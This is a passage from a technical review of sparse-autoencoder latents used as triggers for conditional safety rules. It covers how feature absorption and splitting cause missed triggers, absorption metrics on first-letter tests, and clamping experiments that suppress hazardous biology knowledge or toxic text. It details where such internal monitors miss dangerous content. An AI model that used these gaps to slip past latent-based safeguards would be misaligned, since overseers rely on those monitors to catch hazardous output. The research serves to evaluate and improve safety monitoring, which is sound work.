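| Independent | 63% |
| Independent runs of ten | About 10% |
| All within 2% of texts | 2% |

When errors cluster, they affect fewer texts, but each affected text contains more of them. In the last row, each affected text has an average of 50 spurious firings, enough for the rule to disrupt the model's output throughout. A designer therefore cannot predict from the error rate per token how many users a rule will affect, or how badly, and has to run the rule on whole texts of the kind the model will process.

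## How missed triggers are found and counted

When a rule fires spuriously, someone can inspect the text that set it off, but a missed trigger produces no firing to inspect. Finding one requires starting from text that contains the concept and checking whether the latent is active there, whereas the usual ways of examining a latent start from the texts on which it fires.

### Why labels hide misses

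People usually label latents from their strongest activations. Two latents can have identical lists of these even if one fires on every word starting with S and the other skips a fifth of them. Chanin and colleagues note that most studies of latents look mainly at the strongest activations, and that several more rigorous ones measure only precision. The little earlier work on recall had found it lower than expected, without a good explanation.

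Automated scoring includes texts that do not activate the latent, but few of them can reveal a miss. In the benchmark of Karvonen and colleagues, a language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and a judge then uses the description to predict which of 14 other passages activate it. Two of these passages have the strongest activations, two are sampled with weights based on activation strength, and ten are random. Only the random ten can contain the concept without activating the latent. If 1 per cent of passages contain the concept and the latent misses a fifth of those, the random ten have about a 2 per cent chance of including a miss. In the other 98 per cent of tests, this latent would score the same as one with perfect recall.

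A label that is too broad also creates misses, and such labels can score well on a balanced test. Zhang and colleagues compared several descriptions of latents that fired on nearly all of a letter's tokens and on many others. On a sample with equal numbers of tokens from each group, "contains the letter" had an F1 of 0.78 and "starts with the letter" had 0.56. On the whole vocabulary, every description scored between 0.55 and 0.65. Someone who trusted the balanced test would choose the broad label and expect the rule to fire on many tokens where the latent does not.

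The alternative is to use a set of labelled inputs collected without reference to the latent. The set has to be large, because many absorbed children are rare. If one word makes up 0.2 per cent of a concept's inputs, a random sample of 100 such inputs has an 18 per cent chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 1,500 inputs. This is not a problem for first-letter concepts, because a short program can label the whole vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues used all 168,964 tokens in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary that consist of English letters, with or without a leading space.

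### Counting absorption by ablation

Chanin and colleagues designed their metric to count only the misses that absorption causes. For each letter, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations of 80 per cent of the tokens, and use the remaining tokens for testing.
2. Use k-sparse probing to select the letter's main latents, including all parts of a split.
3. Collect the test tokens that start with the letter, that the probe classifies correctly and on which every main latent is inactive. If there are more than 200, draw 200 at random and estimate the total from those.
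4. For each collected token, estimate how far the model's preference for the correct letter would fall if each active latent were set to zero.
5. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and its cosine similarity with the probe's direction is above 0.025.
6. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of the letter's test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

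The result is the absorption rate:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens of the letter that the probe detects}}$$

The second step keeps ordinary splits out of the count. A latent for lowercase "l" does not fire on "LIFT", but the uppercase latent does, so the token does not reach the third step. The probe condition ensures that a linear classifier could read the letter from the model's activation. The fourth step uses integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path between two inputs to approximate the effect of removing each latent without running the model separately for each one.

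Chanin and colleagues chose the cut-offs by inspecting examples. The similarity cut-off mainly saves computing time by excluding latents that clearly have nothing to do with the letter. They expect almost any value between 0 and 0.05 to work equally well, and they expect the same of any required lead between 0.5 and 3. For "short", the absorbing latent's lead was so large that the choice made no difference. They also tried comparing the correct letter with the highest-scoring wrong letter instead of the average of the other letters, which gave nearly the same pattern with slightly higher rates.

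An absorption rate is much lower than a miss rate if misses have other causes as well. Suppose that 1,000 test tokens start with a letter, and a rule fires whenever any of the letter's main latents is active:

| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Rule fires, probe detects the letter | 800 |
| Rule fires, probe does not detect it | 10 |
| Rule misses, one latent clearly substitutes | 60 |
| Rule misses, probe detects the letter, no clear substitute | 90 |
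| Rule misses, probe does not detect the letter | 40 |

The absorption rate is 60 out of 950, or 6.3 per cent, but the rule misses 190 of the 1,000 tokens. The absorption rate excludes the last row.

The metric probably also undercounts absorption itself, as its designers acknowledge. It ignores tokens on which a main latent still fires weakly, and tokens on which several latents contribute but none contributes clearly more than the others. It also stops working at about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has copied the letter from the word's token to the position where the model will answer, so removing a latent at the word's token no longer affects the answer. Chanin and colleagues therefore report rates only up to layer 17, although they believe absorption continues in later layers.

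### Counting absorption by projection

Karvonen and colleagues replaced ablation with a calculation that works at every layer. Let $p$ be the probe's direction and $d_i$ latent $i$'s decoder direction, both of length 1. The activation extends $x \cdot p$ along the probe's direction, and latent $i$ contributes $f_i(x)\, d_i \cdot p$ to that component in the reconstruction. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents and $A$ that of the absorbing latents:

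$$M = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} f_i(x)\, d_i \cdot p, \qquad A = \sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} f_i(x)\, d_i \cdot p$$

The absorbing latents are the largest other contributors, up to a fixed number, and each must have a minimum cosine similarity with the probe's direction. An input receives a score above zero only if the probe classifies it correctly, $M$ is smaller than $x \cdot p$, and $A$ is at least a set share of $x \cdot p$. Zhang and colleagues, who took their thresholds from this benchmark, give the minimum similarity as 0.025 and the share as 40 per cent. The score is then

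$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

and the dictionary's result is an average over test inputs. Karvonen and colleagues let several latents share the absorption and let the main latents stay weakly active because, in some dictionaries, most cases showed one or both of these patterns.

Four simple inputs show how the two metrics differ. Each has a total of 1 in the parent's direction. The second and third use values close to those from the toy experiments on partial absorption:

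| Input | Main latent's contribution | Other latents' contribution | Absorbed by the ablation metric | Projection score | Rule with a threshold of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full absorption by one latent | 0 | 1.00 | Yes | 1.00 | Misses |
| Strong partial absorption | 0.22 | 0.78 | No | 0.78 | Fires |
| Mild partial absorption | 0.67 | 0.33 | No | 0 | Fires |
| Full absorption by two equal latents | 0 | 0.50 + 0.50 | No | 1.00 | Misses |

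Neither metric matches the rule's behaviour in every row. The ablation metric doesn't count a real miss in the last row, and the projection metric gives a high score in the second row even though the rule fires. That score is still a useful warning, because setting the main latent to zero would leave most of the parent's direction in place.

### Precision, recall and absorption in real dictionaries

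A low L0 favours precision and a high L0 favours recall, so the best balance usually lies in between. For the Gemma Scope dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues found the best average F1 at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in later layers. However, results differed greatly between letters. Rare letters such as Z had their best F1 at the lowest L0, while others did best at around 30 to 50, so the researchers advise against treating any of these values as optimal. A designer who chooses a dictionary by its average score may get one that works poorly for the concept they want to detect.

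Absorption increased with width and decreased with L0 across the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. It showed no obvious trend across layers 0 to 17, but it varied widely from letter to letter. To check whether the effect was specific to these dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues trained a few of their own on the early layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They used a penalty on activation strength for both models and also trained Top-K dictionaries for Llama. Absorption occurred in all of these settings, so it is not confined to one model or training method, but there were too few dictionaries to show much about how the rates compare.

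Zhang and colleagues measured absorption at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with a version of the projection criterion that requires the main latents to be completely silent. Jakub Dvořák (2026), in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, an unreviewed audit, repeated the first-letter measurement on Gemma Scope dictionaries at the same layer. The rates, averaged over letters, depend strongly on L0:

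| Dictionaries | L0 | Absorption rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, about 65,000 latents | 20 to 40 | 22–32% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Top-K, all widths | 160 or more | At most 2.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| ReLU, all widths | 18 to 694 | At most 7.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope, about 16,000 latents | 22 | 12.7% | Dvořák |
| Gemma Scope, about 16,000 latents | 445 | 1.0% | Dvořák |

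These averages give each letter equal weight. When Zhang and colleagues pooled all tokens in the widest Top-K dictionary with an L0 of 40, the rate was 41 per cent. Letters with many tokens must therefore have more absorption than rare ones, and a rule for a common letter would do worse than the average.

A low absorption rate does not make a latent a good trigger. In the ReLU dictionaries with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9 to 70 per cent of a letter's tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these dictionaries simply have no latent for the letter, so nothing absorbs the tokens that the main latents miss. At the other extreme, raising L0 removes absorption but floods the rule with false alarms. The three Top-K dictionaries compared earlier, whose precision fell sharply as $k$ rose, show the combined effect:

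| L0 | Absorption rate, all tokens pooled | F1 of the best-aligned latent |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 0.39 |
| 160 | 3% | 0.55 |
| 640 | 0% | 0.19 |

The dictionary with no measurable absorption has the worst F1 of the three.

### Latents tested against known concepts

In a real model, poor recall might mean that the dictionary is faulty or that the model does not represent the concept as a single direction. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removes the second possibility by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known concepts, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. Each concept occurs in between 0.05 and 40 per cent of inputs, and some tend to occur together. Of these concepts, 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a child occurs only with its parent and never with a sibling. An average input contains 34 concepts.

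The researchers trained dictionaries with 4,096 latents on 200 million of these inputs, at L0 values from 15 to 45. They matched each latent to the concept whose direction was closest to its decoder vector, then counted how often the two were active together. This count includes misses from every cause, including absorption. An absorbed parent's latent keeps the correct decoder direction, so it is still matched to the right concept, and each input where the concept is present but the latent is inactive counts as a miss.

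The best dictionaries reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the same activations, using labels for the 4,096 most frequent concepts, averaged 0.974 (precision 0.980, recall 0.968). As L0 rose, the latents' recall increased and their precision fell, as in language models. Since every concept here really is a direction, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the gap to the dictionaries' design and training.

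When the strength of the concepts varied more, the latents' directions became more accurate, but their F1 as triggers fell in every type of dictionary. The researchers explain that the weakest instances of a concept become hard to tell apart from interference from other concepts.

The averages probably make the dictionaries look better than a designer would find them in practice. They are taken over latents, and 4,096 latents can match at most a quarter of the concepts. The rest add no misses to the score, although a designer who needed one of them would find no latent for it. The artificial data are also partly guesswork, because nobody knows how many concepts a real model contains or how strongly they correlate.

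### Misses with no absorber

In their letter study, Zhang and colleagues found that absorption accounted for only 19 per cent of the tokens missed by the latents they chose to represent each letter. For each letter, they chose the most selective latent that fires on at least 70 per cent of the letter's tokens, and the figure covers all 36 dictionaries. The much higher figure mentioned earlier, 50 to 71 per cent, is for latents chosen for their alignment with the linear probe, in the dictionaries where absorption is most severe.

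This requirement rules out any latent that misses a large share of the letter's tokens because of absorption, though it also lowers precision. In the most common outcome, the chosen latent had a median recall of 0.97 but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has, so only about a third of its firings were correct.

These broad latents missed few tokens, and the model itself represents the letter poorly on most of those. The linear probe identified the letter on 97 per cent of the tokens that such a latent caught, but on only 36 per cent of those it missed. Many of the missed tokens were words from other languages. For example, the latent for B missed Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-", and the latent for M missed those with a prefix that begins with "me".

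Even when the probe detects the letter, the letter's representation may be too weak for the latent to fire. Among the Indonesian verbs that the probe classified correctly and the main latents missed, Zhang and colleagues found absorption in 1 of 84 "ber-" verbs and 6 of the 243 other verbs. A designer who attributed these misses to absorption would usually find no other latent that had taken over.

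The overall miss rate is therefore a poor guide to absorption, with which it had a correlation of only 0.15 across the dictionaries. The correlation rose to 0.95 when Zhang and colleagues counted only misses where another latent that strongly favours the letter was active. They also devised a measure that needs labels but no probe, the share of tokens on which the main latents do not fire but a latent active mainly within the letter does. Across the Top-K dictionaries, this share had a correlation of 0.975 with the projection criterion, and of 0.993 when they also chose the main latents without a probe. Someone with labelled examples of a concept can get a fair estimate of absorption by comparing which latents fire.

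All these measures depend on which human concept someone chose to test. If that concept were "contains st" instead of the letter S, the latent for "st" would be a main latent, and its firings would not count as absorption.

### A disagreement over capitalisation

Almost all measurements of absorption concern spelling. Dvořák applied both metrics to a different property, whether a word starts with a capital letter, using Gemma Scope dictionaries for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. The results conflict:

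| Test on capitalisation | Result | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Projection metric | 0.12 | 0.077 to 0.191 |
| Projection metric with a random direction | 0.03 | 0.014 to 0.081 |
| Ablation metric, 2-billion-parameter model | 0 of 727 tokens | |
| Ablation metric, 9-billion-parameter model | 0 of 273 tokens | 0 to about 0.011 |

The projection metric detects some absorption, though much less than the 0.53 it gives for spelling in the same analysis. The ablation metric detects none. Dvořák concludes that the projection metric over-reports absorption for properties like this one.

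Dvořák checked the most obvious alternative explanations. The larger model answered the capitalisation question correctly 91 per cent of the time, so it could do the task. The ablation metric gave a rate of 0.045 for spelling at the same layer and L0, so it could detect absorption there. He also made the spelling task harder until the model's accuracy fell to about 90 per cent, and the metric still gave rates of roughly 0.017 to 0.035.

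These controls make it hard to dismiss the zero as a fault in the set-up, but they leave open what it means for a trigger rule. Dvořák suggests that the dictionary may spread capitalisation over several latents, as in hedging. The ablation metric would then give zero because no single latent has a clearly larger effect than the others, even if the latents together carry all the information the model uses. A rule keyed to one latent misses a word whenever that latent is inactive, however many other latents are active in its place.

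The projection result is also weak, because it rests on 130 tokens and its interval slightly overlaps that of the random direction. Dvořák also tested a stricter variant of the metric used by Karvonen and colleagues. He counted only cases in which one latent dominates the others, while their metric allows several latents to share the absorption. He acknowledges that capitalisation was the only property outside spelling with enough data, and that all the dictionaries came from one family.

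His audit also shows that the ablation metric depends on how well the model does the task. With the same dictionary throughout, the ablation rate rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as the model's accuracy on first letters rose from 53 to 97 per cent, while the projection metric stayed at around 0.60. A low ablation rate for a concept may therefore partly reflect a model that answers questions about that concept badly. For a rule's designer, the projection metric is better for finding where a concept's direction has gone, and ablation is better for testing whether the model relies on it there.

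### What spelling can show about other concepts

First letters suit these tests because the correct label is never in doubt, the model can identify the letter, and it can give its answer in a single token. Few concepts that a safety rule might target have any of these properties. Nobody can list every text about dangerous biology, and people disagree about borderline cases. A topic also extends over many tokens, so labelers have to mark which ones express it. The ablation metric also needs a prompt that reliably makes the model name the concept in one token.

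Spelling is also unusual because every token is a more specific concept than its first letter, so each letter has thousands of potential absorbers. A concept with ten well-defined subtypes might lose less to absorption, so the rates measured on spelling can't be used to estimate how often a rule about biology or deception would miss.

The spelling experiments do show that a latent with a convincing label can have many unexplained gaps, and that gaps caused by absorption are more common at lower L0 and greater width. Dvořák found a similar dependence on L0 for last letters, but this is still a property of spelling. Even the spelling results may not carry over to a much weaker model. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns in Pythia-160M than in Gemma-2-2B on all their tests that use labelled concepts, and suggest that the smaller model represents such concepts less well.

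Zhang and colleagues went beyond spelling concepts by also testing hand-written word lists, such as weekdays and months within the broader concept of time. They chose a latent that covered each general concept and checked whether it also covered a specific concept within it. In 78 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the type of concept, the latent fired on at least 70 per cent of the specific concept's tokens. A latent chosen for its coverage therefore rarely misses an entire subtype. However, the test used isolated tokens and latents that were often far too broad, so it does not show that a precise latent would cover its subtypes equally well in running text.

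### Sorting the misses of a rule

The tests used in these studies can be combined to find out why a given rule missed an input. The designer needs a labelled set of concept inputs, a linear probe trained on separate examples, and the concept's other main latents from k-sparse probing. For each input on which the rule did not fire, the checks run in this order, and the first one that succeeds gives the cause:

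| Check | Result | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| How far the activation extends along the probe's direction | The probe rejects the input, or the component is far smaller than on inputs that the rule catches | Weakly encoded by the model |
| The concept's other main latents | At least one is active | Split |
| Contributions of the remaining latents along the probe's direction | Latents with a similarity of at least 0.025 together supply at least 40 per cent | Absorbed |
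| The trigger latent's score before any cut-off | Positive | Below threshold |

The check for weak encoding comes before the absorption check because the absorption check uses a ratio. If the activation has only a small component along the probe's direction, a latent that contributes very little can still supply 40 per cent of that component. The component's size matters as well as the probe's classification, since the probe classified hundreds of the missed Indonesian verbs correctly.

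Absorption has to be checked before the threshold because a partially absorbed latent can still have a positive score. If the threshold were checked first, lowering it would seem to fix the miss, but clamping that latent to zero would still leave most of the concept in place. Absorbed latents in Top-K dictionaries often have positive scores too, so the trigger latent's score is worth recording for every miss.

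The token "stal" shows how the checks work for the letter S in Zhang and colleagues' dictionary of about 4,000 latents. The probe detects the letter and no main latent is active, so neither of the first two causes applies. Latent 2108, which responds to "st", has an activation of 22.2. Its similarity to the probe's direction is 0.476, and it supplies about twice as much of that direction as the activation contains, so the miss counts as absorbed. In an early or middle layer, the designer could confirm this by removing the latent and checking whether the model still outputs the letter.

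Some misses will fail all four checks. The concept may lie in the reconstruction error, many latents may each carry a small part of it, or the label may be wrong. These misses need their own category, because adding them to one of the four causes would make that cause look more common than it is.

The designer should weight each miss by how often its input occurs in the text the rule will monitor. The letter studies count every token in the vocabulary once, but in ordinary English one absorbed word such as "she" could cause more missed triggers than a thousand rare words.

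## What experiments with conditional clamping show

In the first-letter tests, the correct label for each token is certain, so researchers can count every missed trigger. Conditional safety rules target broad subjects such as dangerous biology, and researchers have mostly judged them by how the model performs with the rule in place. Performance changes only if the rule fires and clamping then has an effect, so these scores don't separate trigger errors from the effects of clamping.

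### Rules against dangerous biology

Most of these experiments concern unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model and leave the rest intact. Researchers measure the removal with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP-Bio), 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They measure side effects with a few subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Both benchmarks have four options per question, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25.

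Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) introduced the rule that later studies modified in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*. The rule sets a selected latent to a fixed negative value at every token where it is above zero. To choose the latents, they discard any that are active on more than a set share of the tokens in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and keep those most often active on texts related to bioweapons. With a cap of 1 per cent, the example they give, ten latents just below the cap could together still fire on nearly 10 per cent of WikiText tokens.

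The main example is latent 9163, from a dictionary for layer 9 of Google's Gemma-2B. It responds to text about evolution, natural selection, mutations and fitness. Its highest activation was 10.88 on 176,000 tokens from WMDP-Bio, and 2.6 on the same number of tokens from ordinary web pages, where it responded to text about adaptation, survival and advantages. The latent detects text about evolution well, but a rule that uses it to detect dangerous biology will fire on harmless pages. A threshold just above 2.6 would have excluded every activation in the web sample, but also any activations below that threshold in the dangerous material.

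Khoriaty and colleagues changed how latents are selected in a way that addresses this problem. They measured how often each latent was active on two collections of biology texts, one dangerous and one harmless. They discarded latents whose activity on the harmless texts exceeded a cap, then kept those most often active on the dangerous texts. A latent for evolution should fail this test even if it passes one based on Wikipedia. They give 0.0001 as an example of a cap. If that is a share of tokens, ten latents together can fire on at most one in 1,000 tokens of the harmless biology texts.

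They tested the two rules described earlier on Gemma-2-2B, with a layer 7 dictionary of about 16,000 latents. Clamp Prime sets the trigger latents themselves to a negative value, and Refusal Clamp sets a single latent associated with refusals. For comparison, they also trained models with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which changes the model's weights and has no trigger:

| Method | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio | Accuracy on MMLU subjects |
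|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.586 | 0.571 |
| RMU | 0.315 | 0.583 |
| Clamp Prime (5 trigger latents, set to −300) | 0.299 | 0.552 |
| Refusal Clamp (10 trigger latents, threshold 0.05, refusal latent set to −500) | 0.272 | 0.535 |

Refusal Clamp removed about 94 per cent of the model's above-chance accuracy on WMDP-Bio and just over 10 per cent on MMLU. The MMLU loss was about 26 correct answers out of 725 questions. The two clamping rules use different numbers of trigger latents and also clamp different things, so the table does not show whether Refusal Clamp has a stronger effect when it fires or just fires more often.

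Khoriaty and colleagues give an unconvincing reason for the threshold of 0.05. They say that latents are rarely at exactly zero, but in their discussion they also call it rare for a latent to be "exactly non-zero", and then report that at most 19 per cent of latents ever reached zero. Because Gemma Scope dictionaries have learned thresholds, the change from 0 to 0.05 may also have had no effect. Any improvement over the earlier rule more plausibly came from the stricter selection.

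### Deciding once per prompt

Muhamed and colleagues replaced the per-token rule with the prompt-level rule described earlier, which clamps only if selected latents are active on a large enough share of tokens. They usually set the threshold at the 95th percentile of this share on WikiText.

They also select latents differently. For each latent, they average the squared activation over the texts to forget and over the texts to retain, then take the ratio. From the latents with the top 5 per cent of ratios, they pick the 20 with the highest average on the texts to forget. Squaring gives strong activations more weight than a count of firings does, so a latent that fires often but weakly scores lower.

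They tested the method on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, using only questions that the unmodified model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For biology, this left 522 of the 1,273 questions. For each method, they reported the settings that lowered WMDP accuracy most while keeping at least 99 per cent of the MMLU score:

| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU with WMDP-Bio settings | WMDP-Cyber |
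|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Per-token clamping, after Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% | 52.7% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | 88.0% |
| Prompt-level clamping | 29.6% | 99.3% | 26.7% |

This large improvement may not come from better detection of dangerous prompts. With the same latents, the prompt-level rule can only intervene on prompts where the per-token rule would also fire on at least one token, because it requires the share of active tokens to be above zero. The two biology rules in the table used different numbers of latents (20 versus 5) and different clamp values (−500 versus −200). The prompt-level rule also clamps at every token in a prompt it flags, which is a much heavier intervention.

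An ablation separates the effects of some of these changes. At equal clamp strengths, the new latent selection alone lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 8 per cent on average, with similar MMLU scores. Per-token clamping with the new latents also removed the dangerous knowledge at strengths above 100, but it lowered MMLU accuracy, whereas prompt-level clamping kept it above 99 per cent. The prompt-level decision therefore helps mainly by reducing interventions on harmless prompts, which allows a strong clamp with little loss of MMLU accuracy.

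Clamping the whole prompt also makes some missed tokens harmless. If absorption keeps a latent from firing on a few words in a dangerous passage, the software still clamps those words as long as the latent fires on enough other tokens. A prompt made up mostly of absorbed words would stay below the threshold, so the software would not clamp any of it.

Muhamed and colleagues prove that this decision is the best possible at a given rate of false alarms, under a strong assumption. The ratio of a prompt's probability among dangerous texts to its probability among harmless ones must depend only on the share of active tokens, and must never fall as that share rises. Absorption can break this assumption. Two prompts might both have active monitored latents on 2 per cent of their tokens, one because it is about cooking and the other because an absorbing latent fires instead on its dangerous subtopic.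 A classifier that also used the absorbing latent could tell them apart.

### Missed triggers and weak clamps look alike

The filtered questions allow a simple calculation. The unmodified model answers all of them correctly, and a rule that does not fire leaves the model unchanged. If the rule fires on a share $h$ of the questions and the clamped model answers a share $a$ of those correctly, the overall accuracy is

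$$A = (1 - h) + h\,a = 1 - h\,(1 - a)$$

One measured number, $A$, cannot determine both $h$ and $a$, but it does set a minimum for $h$. Since $a$ cannot be negative, $h$ must be at least $1 - A$:

| Rule | Accuracy | Lowest possible $h$ (clamped answers all wrong) | $h$ if clamped answers are guesses | Highest possible $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token clamping | 59.2% | 41% | 54% | 100% |
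| Prompt-level clamping | 29.6% | 70% | 94% | 100% |

The per-token rule may have missed nearly half of the questions, in which case a designer should improve the trigger. Or it may have fired on every question but failed to change many of the answers, in which case the designer should improve the clamp.

Farrell and colleagues give an example in which changing only the clamp value changes the model's answer. A WMDP-Bio question asks why it matters that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. Latent 9163 fires mainly on the correct option, A, which mentions selective pressure. The researchers clamped the latent to values from 0 down to −200. At 0, the model still gave A a probability above 0.99, and at −5 that probability had barely changed. Between −10 and −15, probability moved from A to C, and at about −20 the model gave C more than 0.99. The latent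 fired on the same prompt tokens at every setting, so someone who had tried only −5 could easily have mistaken the unchanged answer for a missed trigger.

The example also shows why clamped answers can be worse than guesses. Clamping made the model confident in a wrong option about the bats rather than uncertain. Because the latent fires on the words of the right option, the clamp may have made the model less likely to choose that option without removing any knowledge. Clamping changed the answer in 19 of the 24 orders in which the options were presented. Across other questions and latents, it changed the answer in 2 to 24 orders.

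Farrell and colleagues separated the effect of the trigger from that of the clamp by keeping the trigger latents and replacing each target with a randomly chosen latent, which they clamped to a large negative value whenever the original latent was active. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, the random targets removed much less knowledge and damaged ordinary text more than the chosen targets did. The trigger was the same in both conditions, so this difference comes from the clamp. On the older Gemma-2B, random targets worked as well as the chosen ones. There, the clamp seems to have caused a general disruption whenever the trigger fired, and the meaning of the clamped latent hardly mattered.

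Muhamed and colleagues made the opposite comparison by varying the threshold of the prompt-level decision. Thresholds above the 95th percentile let more WMDP content pass undetected, and thresholds below the 90th increased side effects on MMLU. Since the threshold affects only when the rule fires, these changes do come from trigger errors. The researchers describe recall on dangerous prompts as high, citing a plot in which the threshold separates most WMDP-Bio questions from MMLU questions.

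Even when a trigger error is certain, the accuracy that remains after clamping does not show whether absorption, splitting or something else caused it.

### Side effects and spurious triggers

The MMLU scores may make these rules look more precise than they are, because most of the subjects have little to do with the targets. Farrell and colleagues tested their biology rule on high school US history, high school geography, college computer science and human aging. Muhamed and colleagues used questions from the same fields for their biology rule. For their cybersecurity rule, they replaced computer science with biology. In each case the closest harmless subject was absent, although a spurious trigger is most likely there. A rule that fired on every sentence about evolution could score almost perfectly on history and geography. (Khoriaty and colleagues list the same four subjects as Farrell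 and colleagues, but a footnote adds college biology. They report only a combined score.)

Farrell and colleagues also measured how much the intervention worsened the model's predictions on 50,000 tokens of web text. Web text includes more kinds of writing, but an average over so many tokens can stay low even if the rule badly disrupts the few passages where it fires. Their biology rule worsened these predictions less than RMU did but lowered MMLU accuracy more, so the two measures of side effects can rank methods differently.

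A harder test comes from Muhamed and colleagues' experiments on MUSE, a benchmark in which the texts to forget and to retain are closely related. In one part, both sets are BBC news articles. In the other, the model has to forget the Harry Potter books but retain a fan encyclopedia about them. The researchers first trained the model on each corpus, then applied prompt-level clamping:

| Score | News, before | News, after | Books, before | Books, after |
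|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the texts to forget | 29.5 | 0.4 | 33.9 | 1.8 |
| Word-for-word recall of those texts | 21.2 | 11.8 | 15.8 | 8.7 |
| Knowledge of the texts to retain | 26.8 | 25.7 | 35.3 | 37.1 |

The rule removed nearly all of the knowledge in the first row and left most of the knowledge of a closely related subject intact, which is better evidence of precision than unchanged performance on a history exam. But the researchers selected the latents using the same texts that the model was meant to forget, so the experiment does not show whether a rule built from one collection of documents would recognise the same subject in another.

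Word-for-word recall fell by less than half. Missed triggers probably account for part of the remaining recall, because the researchers report that lowering the threshold for news from the 95th to the 90th percentile removed more of it. Some of the rest could come from prompts on which the rule fired but the clamp did not prevent recall.

Latents chosen by their labels can need a very different threshold. In another experiment, Muhamed and colleagues searched an online catalogue of latent descriptions for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and took the 20 most relevant latents for each. The best thresholds were 60 per cent of tokens for biology and 20 per cent for cybersecurity. Both rules outperformed RMU and per-token clamping, but the biology rule could easily miss a short dangerous passage in a longer text. Its high threshold also suggests that at least one of the 20 biology latents is active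 on a large share of the tokens in many harmless prompts.

### Toxic language with and without a condition

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, compared conditional rules with an intervention that has no trigger at all. They wrote a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms, found the latents that were active on the most tokens or most strongly, and discarded those with irrelevant descriptions. This left three to eight latents per layer. Instead of clamping, they subtracted a fixed multiple of a latent's decoder direction:

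| Version | Tokens it changes | Latents it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | The one that works best |
| Per input | All, if any token in the input exceeds a latent's threshold | The most active of those above threshold |
| Per token | Only tokens that exceed a latent's threshold | All those above threshold at that token |

The threshold was a tenth of the latent's highest observed activation. GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B generated up to 20 tokens for each of 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. An automatic classifier scored the results.

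On GPT-2 Small, the per-token version left toxicity 0.05 to 0.12 higher than the per-input version, and constant steering reduced it most. Missed triggers could explain this ranking, since the constant version cannot miss, but the versions also use different latents and change different numbers of tokens. Timing may matter too. A latent for swear words fires when the model reads the word, one token after the model chose it, so even a perfect per-token detector would act too late to prevent the first one. The ranking also changed with the model and layer. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the per-token version did better than the per-input version, and both came close to constant steering.

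The same experiments show that a rule can often fire by mistake without much effect on benchmark scores, so benchmarks are a weak measure of side effects. Constant steering behaves like a rule that fires on every token, so it has as many spurious triggers as possible. Goyal and colleagues ran it at full strength on seven standard language benchmarks, and accuracy hardly changed. The largest drops were about 6 per cent on one task for GPT-2 Small and 2 per cent on another for Gemma-2-2B. Yet at 60 per cent of that strength or more, nearly all the text GPT-2 Small generated was incoherent.

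Changing some other latents does affect benchmark scores. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified latents that lead a model to refuse requests. The model resisted misuse better but scored lower on several benchmarks, even on safe inputs. How much a spurious trigger shows up in benchmark scores therefore depends partly on which latent the rule changes.

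Whether a firing is spurious also depends on the rule's purpose. Goyal and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, with per-token steering on, about the history of swear words and the harm done by slurs. The model still gave informative answers but censored or altered some of the words under discussion. The researchers consider this the ideal outcome, but a dictionary publisher would consider the same firings errors.

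To study splitting, they applied constant steering with the best latent from each of two Gemma Scope dictionaries, one with about 16,000 latents and one with about 65,000. Toxicity was 0.062 higher on average with the wider dictionary, where they found that latents for toxic language had split into narrower ones. When they steered with the sum of all the toxic latents' decoder vectors instead, the gap shrank to 0.01. Because the steering was constant, these results aren't direct evidence about missed triggers.

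This is what we would expect if splitting leaves each narrow latent in control of only part of the concept. But the summed vector also steers more strongly because it is longer. Four perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 2, and the sum is longer if they point in similar directions. Since stronger steering reduced toxicity in general, some of the recovery may come from the added strength. Applying a sum of the same length in the narrower dictionary would have helped to separate the two explanations. For a conditional rule, the relevant test would be to count the toxic inputs on which one narrow latent fires and another does not.

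### Concepts that a program can check

Some practical concepts have labels almost as certain as first letters. For example, a program can usually find regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text, in computer code. In the Sieve project, researchers used latents to detect when a model was about to write regular expressions and to steer it away from them. Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) released the project's dictionaries in *sieve coding*. The dictionaries were trained on Python code and instructions about code, and they cover layers 8, 10 and 12 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

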